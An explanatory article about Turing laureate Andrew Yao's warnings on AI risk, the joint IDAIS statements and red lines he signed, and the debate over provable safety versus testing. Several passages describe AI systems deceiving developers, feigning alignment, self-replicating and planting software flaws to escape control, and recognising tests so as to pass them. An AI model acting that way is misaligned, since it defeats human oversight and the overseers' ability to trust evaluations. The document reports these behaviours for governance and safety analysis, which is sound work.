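# Andrew Yao's public statements on AI risk, human control and governance

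## Andrew Yao's career and the settings in which he speaks about AI risk

Andrew Chi-Chih Yao (姚期智, or Yao Qizhi), born in Shanghai in 1946, is a theoretical computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2000 he won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and he remains its only Chinese winner. Since 2023 he has warned in speeches, interviews and joint statements that advanced AI could deceive people, escape human control and threaten human survival. He became famous for work outside AI, and spent most of his career proving theorems about what computers can do, what resources they need, and how they can keep information secret.

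### From Princeton to Tsinghua

Yao earned doctorates in physics from Harvard (1972) and in computer science from the University of Illinois (1975), then held posts at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and, from 1986, Princeton, according to *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, a profile from the Kyoto Prize, a Japanese award he received in 2021. In 2004 he sold his American house, resigned his tenured position at Princeton and joined Tsinghua, according to *China's AI application at forefront of the world* (2024), an interview in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He gave up his US citizenship in 2015.

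In 2005 Yao set up an undergraduate programme at Tsinghua, known as the Yao Class, which took 59 students in its first year. TIME's 2024 profile, *Andrew Yao*, lists the founders of the software company Megvii and the self-driving car company Pony.ai among his former students. He founded Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences in 2011 and is its dean. His Tsinghua staff biography, *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao*, also credits him with setting up four research institutes between 2018 and 2020, including the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which bears his given name and where he is also dean. Since April 2024 he has also led Tsinghua's new College of AI.

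These posts give him a stake in AI's success. The stated goal of Tsinghua University's College of AI is to make major breakthroughs in the foundations and architecture of AI, and most of the recent papers in his staff biography are about getting language models to reason or prove theorems better. He therefore has no obvious professional reason to exaggerate the dangers, although doing so could bring him a reputation for foresight or money for safety research.

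### What his proofs establish

Complexity theory studies how much time, memory or communication solving a problem takes. Its strongest results apply to every possible algorithm, including those nobody has written yet. Cryptography bases security on hard problems. A typical proof shows that anyone who could break a given scheme could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe no computer can solve in reasonable time, so the guarantee depends on that belief being correct.

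The Turing Award announcement, *Princeton University's Andrew Chi Chih Yao Wins the ACM's 2000 A. M. Turing Award* (2001), gives an example of Yao's contribution. A pseudorandom number generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Before Yao, according to the announcement, the quality of such a generator was "an empirical opinion". Yao defined a generator as good if no test that runs in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length) can tell its output from true randomness. He then proved that a generator meets this definition if nobody can efficiently predict its next bit, so proving that the next bit is unpredictable is enough to show that the generator passes every efficient test, including tests no one has thought of.

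Yao's best-known problem comes from his 1982 paper *Protocols for Secure Computations*. Two millionaires want to find out which of them is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth, and they have no trusted friend to ask. They use a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do and hard to reverse. Alice publishes such a function, E, and keeps the method of reversing it secret. She has *i* million and Bob has *j* million, both whole numbers from 1 to 10. In this example, *i* is 5 and *j* is 7.

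1. Bob picks a large random number *x*, computes *k* = E(*x*), and sends Alice the number *k* − *j* + 1, which here is *k* − 6.
2. Alice takes the ten consecutive numbers that start with the one she received and reverses E on each. The seventh result is Bob's *x*, but she has no way of knowing which of the ten it is.
3. She picks a random prime *p* and keeps only the remainder of each result after division by *p*. (She tries new primes until the ten remainders all lie at least 2 apart.)
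4. She sends Bob *p* and the ten remainders in order, leaving the first *i* as they are and adding 1 to each of the others. Here the sixth to tenth carry the extra 1.
5. Bob looks only at the *j*-th number. If it equals the remainder of his own *x*, Alice has at least as much as he does. The seventh number is off by one, so Bob is richer, and he tells her so.

Alice has seen one number from Bob, and it fits all ten possible values of his wealth equally well. Bob recognises one number in Alice's list but cannot tell whether the others include the extra 1. Alice sends remainders because, if she had sent the full results, Bob could have put each one through the public function and seen which ones she had changed.

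Yao was not satisfied with this, because Bob could keep calculating afterwards. He could try random numbers until he found the one behind the ninth place in the list, which would tell him whether Alice had at least 9 million. The only obstacle is the amount of calculation this takes, so the formal definition of privacy has to limit how much each party can do. It requires that, after any feasible amount of further calculation, each party will almost certainly know nothing about the other's number beyond what the answer implies. Yao proved that a protocol meeting this standard exists for every yes-or-no question about two private numbers, with the permitted error and the chance of failure as small as one likes.

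The paper is equally exact about the limits of its results. The theorem assumes that suitable one-way functions are available and that both people follow the rules. A further theorem shows that the chance of undetected cheating can be made as small as one likes, with one exception. No protocol can prevent Alice from behaving throughout as if she had a different fortune. The method therefore protects the comparison but cannot verify the figures that people bring to it. Privacy also requires more communication. For a randomly chosen question about two *n*-bit numbers, where *n* is large, the parties must exchange more than 2^(n/2) bits, whereas *n* bits would be enough without the privacy requirement.

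### The terms in his warnings

The warnings use a few terms that people often confuse. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Deception means that an AI system leads people to believe something false in order to reach a goal, so an ordinary wrong answer does not count. AI developers themselves have already reported systems that deceived to achieve an objective or feigned agreement with human values, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

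Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. An existential risk is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. If a company loses control of one system for an afternoon, that accident, even a bad one, is not existential because the company can recover. An existential risk can also arise without loss of control, since people could do irreparable harm with a system that obeys them perfectly.

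The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so English versions of Yao's Chinese statements can differ. In Global Times, he speaks of "AI security governance", while in the business news outlet Yicai he speaks of "safety governance". The two phrases probably translate the same Chinese expression, so the difference in wording should not be taken as a difference in meaning.

### Speeches, interviews and joint statements

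Yao's public talks are the best evidence of his views when a recording or full text exists. Singer and colleagues quote several sentences in English from his remarks at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai and cite the conference's own page for the opening ceremony. Edited translations are weaker evidence. The College of AI's website carries a message from Yao that it describes as "excerpted and translated" from a talk to undergraduates in May 2025. The college chose both the passages and the English wording, so readers can learn the general sense of what he said, but not whether he said that something "will" happen or "could".

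In interviews, Yao's views reach readers through a reporter. Jin (2025), in *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, reports for Yicai that Yao thinks AGI is arriving faster than expected and that AI, unlike traditional algorithms, lacks theoretical guarantees. The English article contains no direct quotations. According to Jin, Yao pointed out that "several experts" expect AI to become smarter than humans and hard to control, but the article does not make clear whether he agrees.

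Even a direct quotation can be poor evidence of how Yao would describe AI risk in his own words. Global Times quotes him at length on crises that include AI "surpassing human control", on the lack of consensus about managing them, and on society's failure to keep pace despite promising first steps. Those sentences follow, almost clause by clause, the abstract of "Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress", which he and two dozen other researchers had published in *Science* a month earlier. He may well have supplied the passage in writing. It is good evidence that he was willing to stand by the article in a Chinese state newspaper.

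A joint statement shows what Yao was willing to sign. The most important ones come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that he helped to found. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the London meeting of April 2026, describes the participants as drafting the text together before they signed it. Yao therefore had the chance to object to the wording, which ties him to it more closely than signing a finished petition would. Even so, no single sentence can be attributed to him. Omissions are even harder to interpret, because any other signatory may have insisted on them.

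### Political limits and foreign audiences

Statements like these may not reflect what the speaker believes, because Chinese experts speak within limits that the Communist Party sets, and some of what they say about AI risk might be meant for foreigners. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay about three of Yao's colleagues in the field (Huang Tiejun, Zhou Bowen and Zhang Bo), acknowledges that prudent people in China avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and that prominent figures sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But it argues that experts have considerable leeway within their own subject when the leadership has not settled on a policy, and that what they choose to say then is some indication of what they think.

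AI risk seems to be a permitted subject in China. In 2021, ethical norms from China's science ministry already called for AI to remain under human control, and in July 2024 the party's leadership set the goal of a system for supervising AI safety, without specifying which risks it had in mind. Singer and colleagues, who trace this history, also find that economic growth through AI remained the more urgent priority. So Yao was free to talk about human control, and doing so probably took little courage. But no official position they describe required him to say that humanity might not survive. Limits on public speech make his silence harder to interpret than his statements. If he rarely criticises Chinese laboratories or ministries in public, that is little evidence of what he thinks of them.

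The essay answers the objection that such statements are meant to mislead foreigners by noting that most of its sources are in Chinese and on local platforms, and that many are speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences which nobody promoted abroad. This would be a very inefficient way to mislead foreigners. The argument is strong for the three scientists it concerns but applies only partly to Yao, because IDAIS is international by design, the World AI Conference is also a diplomatic meeting on AI governance, and the Global Times interview appeared in English. His Chinese-language remarks to Chinese listeners therefore deserve extra weight.

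According to the essay, the motive in some cases may instead be a wish to belong to a global class of farsighted technologists, and this is more likely the more recent and less substantive a person's engagement is. Yao's public warnings are fairly recent, but he has also contributed research. His staff biography lists a 2024 paper, with many co-authors, on screening orders for synthetic DNA "verifiably and privately". It applies the kind of cryptography he pioneered to the danger that someone orders the ingredients of a pathogen.

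### His standing with the leadership

Singer and colleagues explain that academics are among the main channels through which policy ideas reach China's leaders. They count Yao among the influential experts who have gained a more prominent platform through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions launched in 2025. Based on a speech by President Xi Jinping, they think these experts "may be influencing" the leadership's thinking, but they do not single out Yao.

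The most direct evidence about Yao himself is a letter that Xi sent him in June 2024. Xinhua's *Xi replies to Tsinghua professor, urging more contributions to education, science* (2024) reports that Yao had written first, describing his twenty years of teaching and research at Tsinghua and his determination to contribute to China's "great rejuvenation". The full Chinese text of Xi's reply, *习近平给中国科学院院士、清华大学教授姚期智的回信* (2024), is dated 11 June. It is a few sentences long and does not mention artificial intelligence. Xi praises Yao's patriotism and his results in teaching and research, and hopes that he will keep finding ways to train innovative talent, bring disciplines together and help China towards self-reliance in science and technology.

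Xi's letter therefore shows high official regard for Yao as a teacher and scientist, but it is no evidence that Xi shares his fears. NUAA's *基层党支部理论学习清单* (2024), a reading list for party branches at an aeronautics university in Nanjing, sets the letter for study in July 2024 alongside Xi's speeches on party discipline and science. It was Yao who connected the occasion with AI risk. The Global Times interview appeared nine days after the date on the letter and was mostly about his gratitude for it, but he also called on China to work with foreign experts on governing AI so that the technology would not endanger human civilisation.

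## Joint warnings and conference speeches, 2023 and 2024

Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) reports that Yao was already mentioning AI safety in public talks around 2020. In 2023 he did so more often and with more urgency. That October he co-convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning and, like Yao, a Turing Award winner; Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu who had moved to Tsinghua.

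### One statement before Bletchley

Nineteen people signed the meeting's statement. Russell's research centre, CHAI, published the full text in English and Chinese in a press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). It appeared on 31 October, the day before the British government opened its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

The signatories thought that malicious users could easily get round the safety filters on existing models, and that such models might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction. They also warned that future systems might escape human control altogether, and that even aligned systems could destabilise institutions or strip them of power. They concluded that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version is firmer, using *jiang* (将), "will", where the English has "may".

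The signatories wanted governments to register every model above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, to monitor large data centres, and to make developers accept independent audits. They also wanted red lines. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately, and developers would have to satisfy regulators beforehand that their systems would not cross any. The signatories also said leading developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

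Press reports that week described a statement, signed by Yao and other Chinese academics attending Bletchley, that called for an international regulatory body and for 30% of research budgets to go to safety. This is almost certainly the same text. The timing matches, as do the warning about the coming decades and the proposals for registration, audits and shutdown procedures. The two discrepancies look like a journalist's paraphrase. The signatories asked for one third of research budgets, and for an "international coordination process", which is much weaker than a regulator.

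Yao's comment in the press release is mild. He stressed that people should "work together as a global community to ensure the safe progress of AI", while Russell said that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." Yao's 2023 references to existential risk therefore come from a text he signed with eighteen other people.

At the summit, China and 28 other parties signed the Bletchley Declaration, but as Sheehan points out, this placed no new requirements on them. Europe has since made some progress on registration. Under the EU's AI Act, developers have had to notify the European Commission since August 2025 of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

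### From faster computers to lost control

Also in October 2023, Yao and 24 co-authors released *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), a paper that sets out the reasoning behind such demands. Four of the 25 were based in China. *Science* published the final version in May 2024. The paper starts from the growth in computing. Each year, investment in training the most advanced models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times as cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times as efficient. Together, these trends increased what a training run could achieve roughly tenfold a year. Companies had the cash to make their largest runs 100 to 1,000 times bigger, and AI was starting to speed up the programming and chip design on which further progress depends. Yao and his co-authors saw no reason for progress to stop at human level, and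 thought that systems better than people in many critical fields might arrive within this decade or the next.

Companies want AI systems that act on their own. Someone could deliberately give such a system a harmful goal, or it could acquire one by accident, because the reward used in training rarely captures everything the developer wants and the training data never covers every situation the system will meet later. A system with a harmful goal and enough skill might win people's trust, acquire money, copy itself across servers as computer worms do, or plant security flaws in software and exploit them. People might then be unable to intervene.

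Humans could also hand over control bit by bit, without any plotting by AI. As AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, companies and armies that insist on checking its decisions will lose to those that do not. Yao and his co-authors write that either route could lead to an irreversible loss of control and, at worst, human extinction.

The authors do not estimate how likely any of this is. The first route was more speculative when they wrote, since they acknowledged that researchers had seen some of the relevant failures only in theory or in laboratory experiments. The second route needs only ordinary competition, so it could occur even if no AI system ever schemed against people. Competition also explains why the authors look to governments, because a company that slows down alone falls behind.

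They argue for acting early because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too soon. This is persuasive if extinction is a real possibility, but premature rules also do harm, especially if progress stalls. To address this, they propose strict requirements that would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capabilities and relax if progress slowed. Regulators would leave small, predictable models and low-risk academic research largely alone.

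The paper calls on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and on public funders to match that share. It also says developers should have to produce a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system's risks are acceptable, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. The paper puts the burden on developers because tests can reveal a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out. Until regulation is ready, it says, companies should publish "if-then" commitments, which specify what they will do if a model has a given dangerous capability.

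The paper's requests to governments go further than those in the October statement. Under the paper's proposals, regulators would protect whistleblowers, require incident reports, and give outside auditors access to models' inner workings from the start of development. Courts would be able to hold developers liable for harm they could have foreseen and prevented. For exceptionally capable systems, governments would be ready to license development, restrict what the systems may do on their own, and halt work altogether.

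The paper came out just before a second summit, in Seoul. Philip Torr, one of the paper's authors, called in a University of Oxford release (2024) for a move "from vague proposals to concrete commitments". The if-then proposal fared best, though only through voluntary pledges. In Seoul, leading AI companies pledged to put safeguards on their large models, and Sheehan records that Zhipu AI became the first Chinese company to sign.

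The spending target has seen less progress. Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety, so spending a third on it would have been an enormous change. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reports that a speaker at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2025 was still suggesting that at least a third of computing resources should go to keeping AI aligned.

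### The Beijing red lines

The October statement had called for red lines without naming any. Yao and the other scientists listed five when they met again in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, this time with Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they are:

1. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people have explicitly approved this and are helping. Building a new system that is at least about as capable also counts.
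2. No AI system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
3. No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other lines.

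The lines differ in kind, which affects how they could be enforced. The first, fourth and fifth concern a system's abilities, so an inspector could in principle test for them before release. But banning an ability also rules out useful systems. A model good enough at finding security holes to protect a bank may also be good enough to attack one. The second line concerns conduct, which is harder to test in advance, and "unduly" leaves a lot to judgement, since an AI agent that manages a company's money gains influence simply by doing its job well. The fifth is narrower than a general ban on deception, since a system could lie to customers without crossing it.

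For enforcement, the signatories proposed that countries register large models and training runs, and that international auditors check national rules against a common standard. A country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous testing or mathematical proof.

The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes a second-day meeting with senior Chinese officials and chief executives, where officials "expressed enthusiasm" for the statement. The organisers have an obvious interest in reporting this, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything. It is more telling that Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the statement two months before his company signed the Seoul pledges.

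The idea of red lines has spread since then. The World Economic Forum (2025) proposed behavioural red lines against unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems and helping with weapons of mass destruction, and cited the Beijing statement as a similar concept. In China, the standards body TC260 published a draft list of possible standards in January 2025 that included loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. A draft list of standards falls far short of an internationally audited ban, and the scientists again asked for verifiable global red lines when they met in Shanghai in July 2025.

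### What Yao said in Shanghai in July 2024

Yao spoke twice at WAIC in Shanghai on 4 July 2024, in a round table on the main stage and in a keynote at a governance forum. His remarks are known mostly from reporters' summaries.

At the round table, Yao sorted the risks of AI into three kinds. According to Gao, Ye and colleagues (2024), writing in Chinese in the Shanghai newspaper Xinmin Evening News, these were existing internet risks, enlarged by AI; social risks, such as unemployment that upends the structure of society; and a risk to survival, because AI's disruptive force may be too great. Yao added that scientists like him cared more about the first and the third. Zhang (2024), in an article machine-translated into English, lists the same three kinds. Zhang also reports Yao's worry that people have created a new species that may be much more powerful than they are, and that living with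 it will be a major challenge. By mid-2024, Yao was raising the question of human survival in his own name before a Chinese audience.

The claim that AI makes data security a hundred times harder concerns the first kind of risk. In the Xinmin account, information technology had already made data hard to manage, and AI will make it a hundred times harder. In the English version, *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder* (Sun, 2024), AI has already done so. Neither article gives a unit of difficulty or a calculation, so the number is best read as emphasis.

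Yao said in his keynote that large models tend to retain private data and that research on protecting it was at an early stage, according to I-AIIG's *World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2024 • Forum on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), a report by the Tsinghua institute that organised the forum. The owner of a database can delete a record or restrict who sees it, but once a model has learned from that record, traces of it are spread through the model's parameters. They are hard to find and remove, and a cleverly worded prompt may extract them.

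The keynote also contained a different list: risks from information, physical and biological intelligence, and threats to existence. The two lists overlap on the most severe risks, but only the first includes unemployment. Yao seems to have reorganized the subject for each audience, and neither list should be treated as a settled theory. He also called for work on alignment and ways to measure it, mentioned provably safe AGI as part of a theoretical framework, and wanted China to build a governance system suited to its own conditions.

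His policy message was fairly general. SHINE's *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance* (2024) reports him as saying that the world urgently needed rules for super-large models, and that safety governance had become its own field, drawing on AI, cryptography, law, business and politics. Zhang Yi (2024), in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily, reports his reason that AI touches almost every industry and so creates many kinds of risk, which scientists cannot manage without officials, lawyers and economists. Sheehan places him among those at the conference who argued for urgently shifting research towards safety, whereas Gao Wen, another leading Chinese computer scientist, described AGI as a distant possibility.

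### The thousand-trillion-dollar sum

Raj Reddy, another Turing Award winner at the round table, said that if AI made everyone ten times as productive, world output could rise from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion a year. The forecast is easy to credit to Yao by mistake because Sun's article puts it directly under a headline that names him, with the words "he noted". The body of the article makes clear that Reddy was speaking, and the Xinmin account also attributes the tenfold productivity claim to him.

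The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that AI speeds up all work equally, that everyone keeps working the same hours, and that energy, materials and demand all keep pace. The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If AI makes a share *s* of all work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, and the economy needs both in fixed proportions, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s* + *s*/10). When *s* is a half, the factor is only 1.8, and world output reaches about $180 trillion. Even when *s* is nine-tenths, the factor is 5.3. The second assumption is hard to reconcile with Yao's own worry about unemployment.

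Reddy's calculation also has no date. The world economy would have to grow by nearly 26% a year to increase tenfold within a decade. The investment bank CICC (2024) estimated that same month that AI would raise China's output in 2035 by 9.8% above its baseline, or 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. That estimate could prove far too low, but the gap shows how heavily the tenfold figure depends on its premise.

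### AI safety as a global public good

Yao attended the third dialogue in Venice in September 2024. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) prints the dialogue's statement in full. Its theme was that AI safety is a "global public good", which benefits every country, including those that don't contribute. Each country is therefore tempted to leave the work to others. The October 2023 statement had already used the phrase, but the signatories now concluded that states should treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their rivalry over AI capabilities.

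The first of their three proposals was an international body in which national safety authorities would agree on a minimum set of precautions, including model registration, incident reports, contingency plans and "tripwires" (capability levels that trigger action). States could enforce the rules by making market access depend on compliance, as in the Beijing plan. Fortune (2024) emphasized this body in its coverage.

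The second proposal builds on the safety cases in the *Science* paper. Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. Developers of models above the threshold would have to submit a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community, and governments could forbid further training or release until independent experts approved the analysis. Monitoring would continue after release, and the model would be shut down safely if it ended up in conditions its safety case did not cover.

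The third was a set of international funds for research on safety and verification. This statement calls for the funds to grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research, in place of the earlier one-third target. Part of the money would go to methods that let one state check another state's claims, such as a declaration of a large training run, without seeing the other's secrets.

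This resembles the problem of Yao's two millionaires and has the same weakness, since someone can enter a false figure. Cryptography can protect the figures a laboratory submits, but other checks are needed to show that they describe the real training run. The signatories therefore also suggested independent audits, audit trails in software, and mechanisms built into AI chips.

A few days before the meeting, Sheehan wrote that there was little to expect from governments, because China and the United States each have good grounds to suspect the other's intentions and will be under immense pressure to build very powerful AI first if it is near. He thought binding agreements were unlikely but narrower cooperation was possible, as when the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. No comparable safety technology for AI existed at the time,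 which is a fair argument for the third proposal even if the first fails.

Progress since then has been mostly national. The signatories had asked states to fund AI safety institutes properly, and in February 2025 China gained its own counterpart to those institutes, CnAISDA. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a review by the American research institute MIRI, names Yao among CnAISDA's leaders. The international body that had been requested still did not exist when the scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025.

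A year later Xi Jinping addressed WAIC and spoke of "inherent and secondary risks". DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert commentary from Stanford, suggests the phrase could reflect a growing worry about AI systems that behave unpredictably. It also finds that the party seems to understand human control broadly, as preserving human judgement and power, whereas Western debate concentrates on existential risk from superintelligence. Chinese leaders and the Venice signatories may therefore have different dangers in mind when they call for human control.

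## The case for AI with mathematical safety guarantees

In July 2025, Yao told Yicai that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. A theoretical guarantee is a mathematical proof that an algorithm behaves as stated on every input its assumptions cover. His remark connects AI safety with the kind of work that made him famous. He gave it as a reason why safety will matter even more once AGI has many commercial uses. In Jin's paraphrase, Yao does not ask for such proofs for AI but offers governance as the remedy. He said nobody can predict how AI will change society, but people everywhere can live better as long as safety governance works.

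### Yao's remarks on provable safety

Provably safe AGI, which Yao spoke about in his July 2024 keynote, is AGI that has been proven, and not only tested, to meet a written safety requirement. The organisers' summary does not explain how he thought it could be built. In Paris in February 2025, he spoke about the growth of technical safety teams in China and about international cooperation, according to a one-sentence summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

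Yao came closest to a theory of AI safety guarantees in his speech "The Power and Limits of AI" at WAIC on 19 July 2026. 胡 (2026), in *姚期智：如果未来5-10年量子AI登场，人类将获得全新的认知工具*, quotes him as saying that AI, however much data it has, is still a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and cannot solve problems that no Turing machine can solve. He gave two examples from cryptography of barriers that AI cannot cross. 胡 also paraphrases him as saying that understanding such limits is crucial to safe and controllable AI, but the otherwise almost identical report by 香港中通社, *中國學者姚期智：量子AI將成全新認知工具* (2026), omits this remark.

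The joint statements Yao signed are more explicit. The Beijing red lines named mathematical proof as one way developers could show that a system is safe, and the Shanghai statement of July 2025 called for "safe-by-design" research, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports. In his own remarks, Yao sees the missing guarantee as a reason for concern and provable safety as a subject for theory. Those remarks do not show that he thinks provable safety is achievable for AGI or that he wants governments to require it.

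### What a proof covers

Insertion sort, a simple way to put a list in order, takes the items one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. The output must be in order and contain exactly the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that deleted everything would pass. A single item is always in order. If the first *k* items are in order, inserting the next one leaves *k* + 1 items in order and loses none. So we can prove, without running the program, that it sorts every list, whatever its length and contents. We can also prove that it needs at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* items, or 499,500 for a thousand, because inserting item *k* + 1 takes at most *k* comparisons.

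Cryptographic proofs, including Yao's own, are equally general but depend on an assumption. Yao's example in 2026 was ElGamal encryption. The receiver chooses a secret number *x* and publishes *g* and *g*^*x*, calculated in a suitable finite number system. To send a message *m*, the sender picks a random *y* and transmits *g*^*y* and the product of *m* and a mask, *g*^(*xy*). The receiver knows *x*, so she can calculate the mask from *g*^*y* and divide it out. The assumption is that nobody who sees only *g*, *g*^*x* and *g*^*y* can efficiently tell the mask from a random number in the same system.

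Suppose an attacker had a fast program that could tell the encryptions of two messages apart clearly more often than by chance. If a random mask replaced the real one, the program could only guess, because a random mask hides the message completely. The attacker could therefore use the program's success rate to tell which kind of mask was in use, which contradicts the assumption that nobody can do this. The argument holds whether the attacker is a person, an ordinary program or an AI, which is why Yao chose the example.

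According to 胡, Yao said that ElGamal provably resists attack by any computer system. This is too strong if it includes quantum computers, since a large enough one could calculate *x* from *g*^*x* using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm. Yao's other example, quantum key distribution, avoids this problem in principle because its security depends on physics. The ElGamal proof also covers only eavesdropping. Someone who can alter the transmission can double its second part, and the receiver will then read 2*m*. An AI could also bypass the encryption by persuading the receiver to reveal *x*.

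### Why a trained network has no comparable proof

A large language model is also a program whose developers know every step of its arithmetic, but nobody designed its behaviour step by step. Training starts with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and repeatedly changes them so that the outputs score better on examples. Theorists can prove things about this procedure, for instance that under certain conditions the average error on new examples will probably be small if they come from the same source as the training examples. Such a result does not guarantee a small error on every prompt, and it does not apply when users ask for something unlike the training data.

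The proof for insertion sort works because each step has a known purpose and brings the list closer to meeting a requirement that is easy to write down. Developers of a language model cannot say what most of its individual parameters are for, and they have no exact requirement that they could prove it meets. They also cannot check every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments allows 10^5000 different prompts of a thousand fragments.

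Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for inventing model checking, drew a similar conclusion in Shanghai in October 2025. Model checking automatically searches the states a design can reach for any that violate a requirement, and chipmakers use it to find errors. Wu (2025), in *Turing Award Laureate*, reports Sifakis's view that engineers cannot use it to check an AI system against a rule such as "never harm humans", because it needs a mathematical model of the system's behaviour and "we cannot extract mathematical models" from neural networks.

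This is too strong if taken literally. A network's parameters describe it exactly in mathematical terms, and in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of small networks, with 300 units each, that were meant to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. But those networks took in only a few measurements, such as distance and speed, and the requirements were simple inequalities. A chatbot accepts any text, and nobody has expressed the requirement that it avoid harmful output in that form.

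The theorem Yao cited in 2026 also limits what proof can do, although 胡 does not report him saying so. No program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. So no safety checker can take any program and always give the right answer about its behaviour. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, especially if the designers planned for proof from the start.

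### What testing can establish

Without a proof, developers rely on tests. If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. So after *n* tests without a failure, developers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is one in a thousand for 3,000 tests. A system that passed all 3,000 and is used a million times a day could still fail a thousand times a day. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion tests without a failure.

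Even this modest result holds only if the tests resemble real use. If 1% of real use is unlike anything in the tests, the system might fail every time in that 1%, so the upper limit on its failure rate cannot fall below 1% however many tests it passes. Sifakis made this objection to self-driving car companies in October 2026, telling 吴 (2026), in *图灵奖得主希发基思：警惕AI“要挟式”示强，AI闯祸必须对开发者追责*, that high simulated mileage means little unless you know which situations, weather conditions and system settings it covered. He added that the industry still lacks a good theory of which dangerous situations a test should include.

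The calculation is invalid if the system behaves differently during testing. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them will pass all 3,000, but could still have any failure rate in use. Attackers cause a similar problem because they do not choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a billion makes the model help with a bioweapon, an attacker will search for that prompt.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

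In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk about a paper he had written with Steve Omohundro, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) argued that guardrails which merely try to prevent harm are not enough against a superintelligent adversary, or a person with superintelligence at his disposal. He wanted proof that the laws of physics ruled the harm out, which is a stricter standard than an argument that would persuade a judge. The Decoder's *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof* explains that Omohundro is also a physicist and AI researcher, and that Tegmark's Future of Life Institute had helped launch the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

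David Dalrymple and colleagues turned the idea into a general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Tegmark, Omohundro, Bengio and Russell were among the co-authors. Yao had no part in either paper, so his remarks about guarantees should not be read as support for everything in them. The scheme has three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
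2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification as long as the world model is right. The proof may only put a limit on the probability of failure.

For example, an AI might run the gates of a dam. In the world model, rivers and rain raise the water by at most 2 centimetres an hour, and fully open gates lower it by 3 centimetres an hour. The specification is that the water must never pass the 100-centimetre mark. At the start of every hour, a small program checks the level and, if it is above 98, holds the gates fully open for that hour, whatever the AI commands. If the level starts the hour at 98 or below, it cannot end above 100, even with the gates shut. If it starts between 98 and 100, it ends at least 1 centimetre lower. So if the water starts below the mark, it never passes it.

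This proof holds whatever the AI does, so nobody has to understand the neural network. That is the approach's main attraction, because it avoids the obstacle Sifakis described, but it shifts the difficulty to the world model and the specification.
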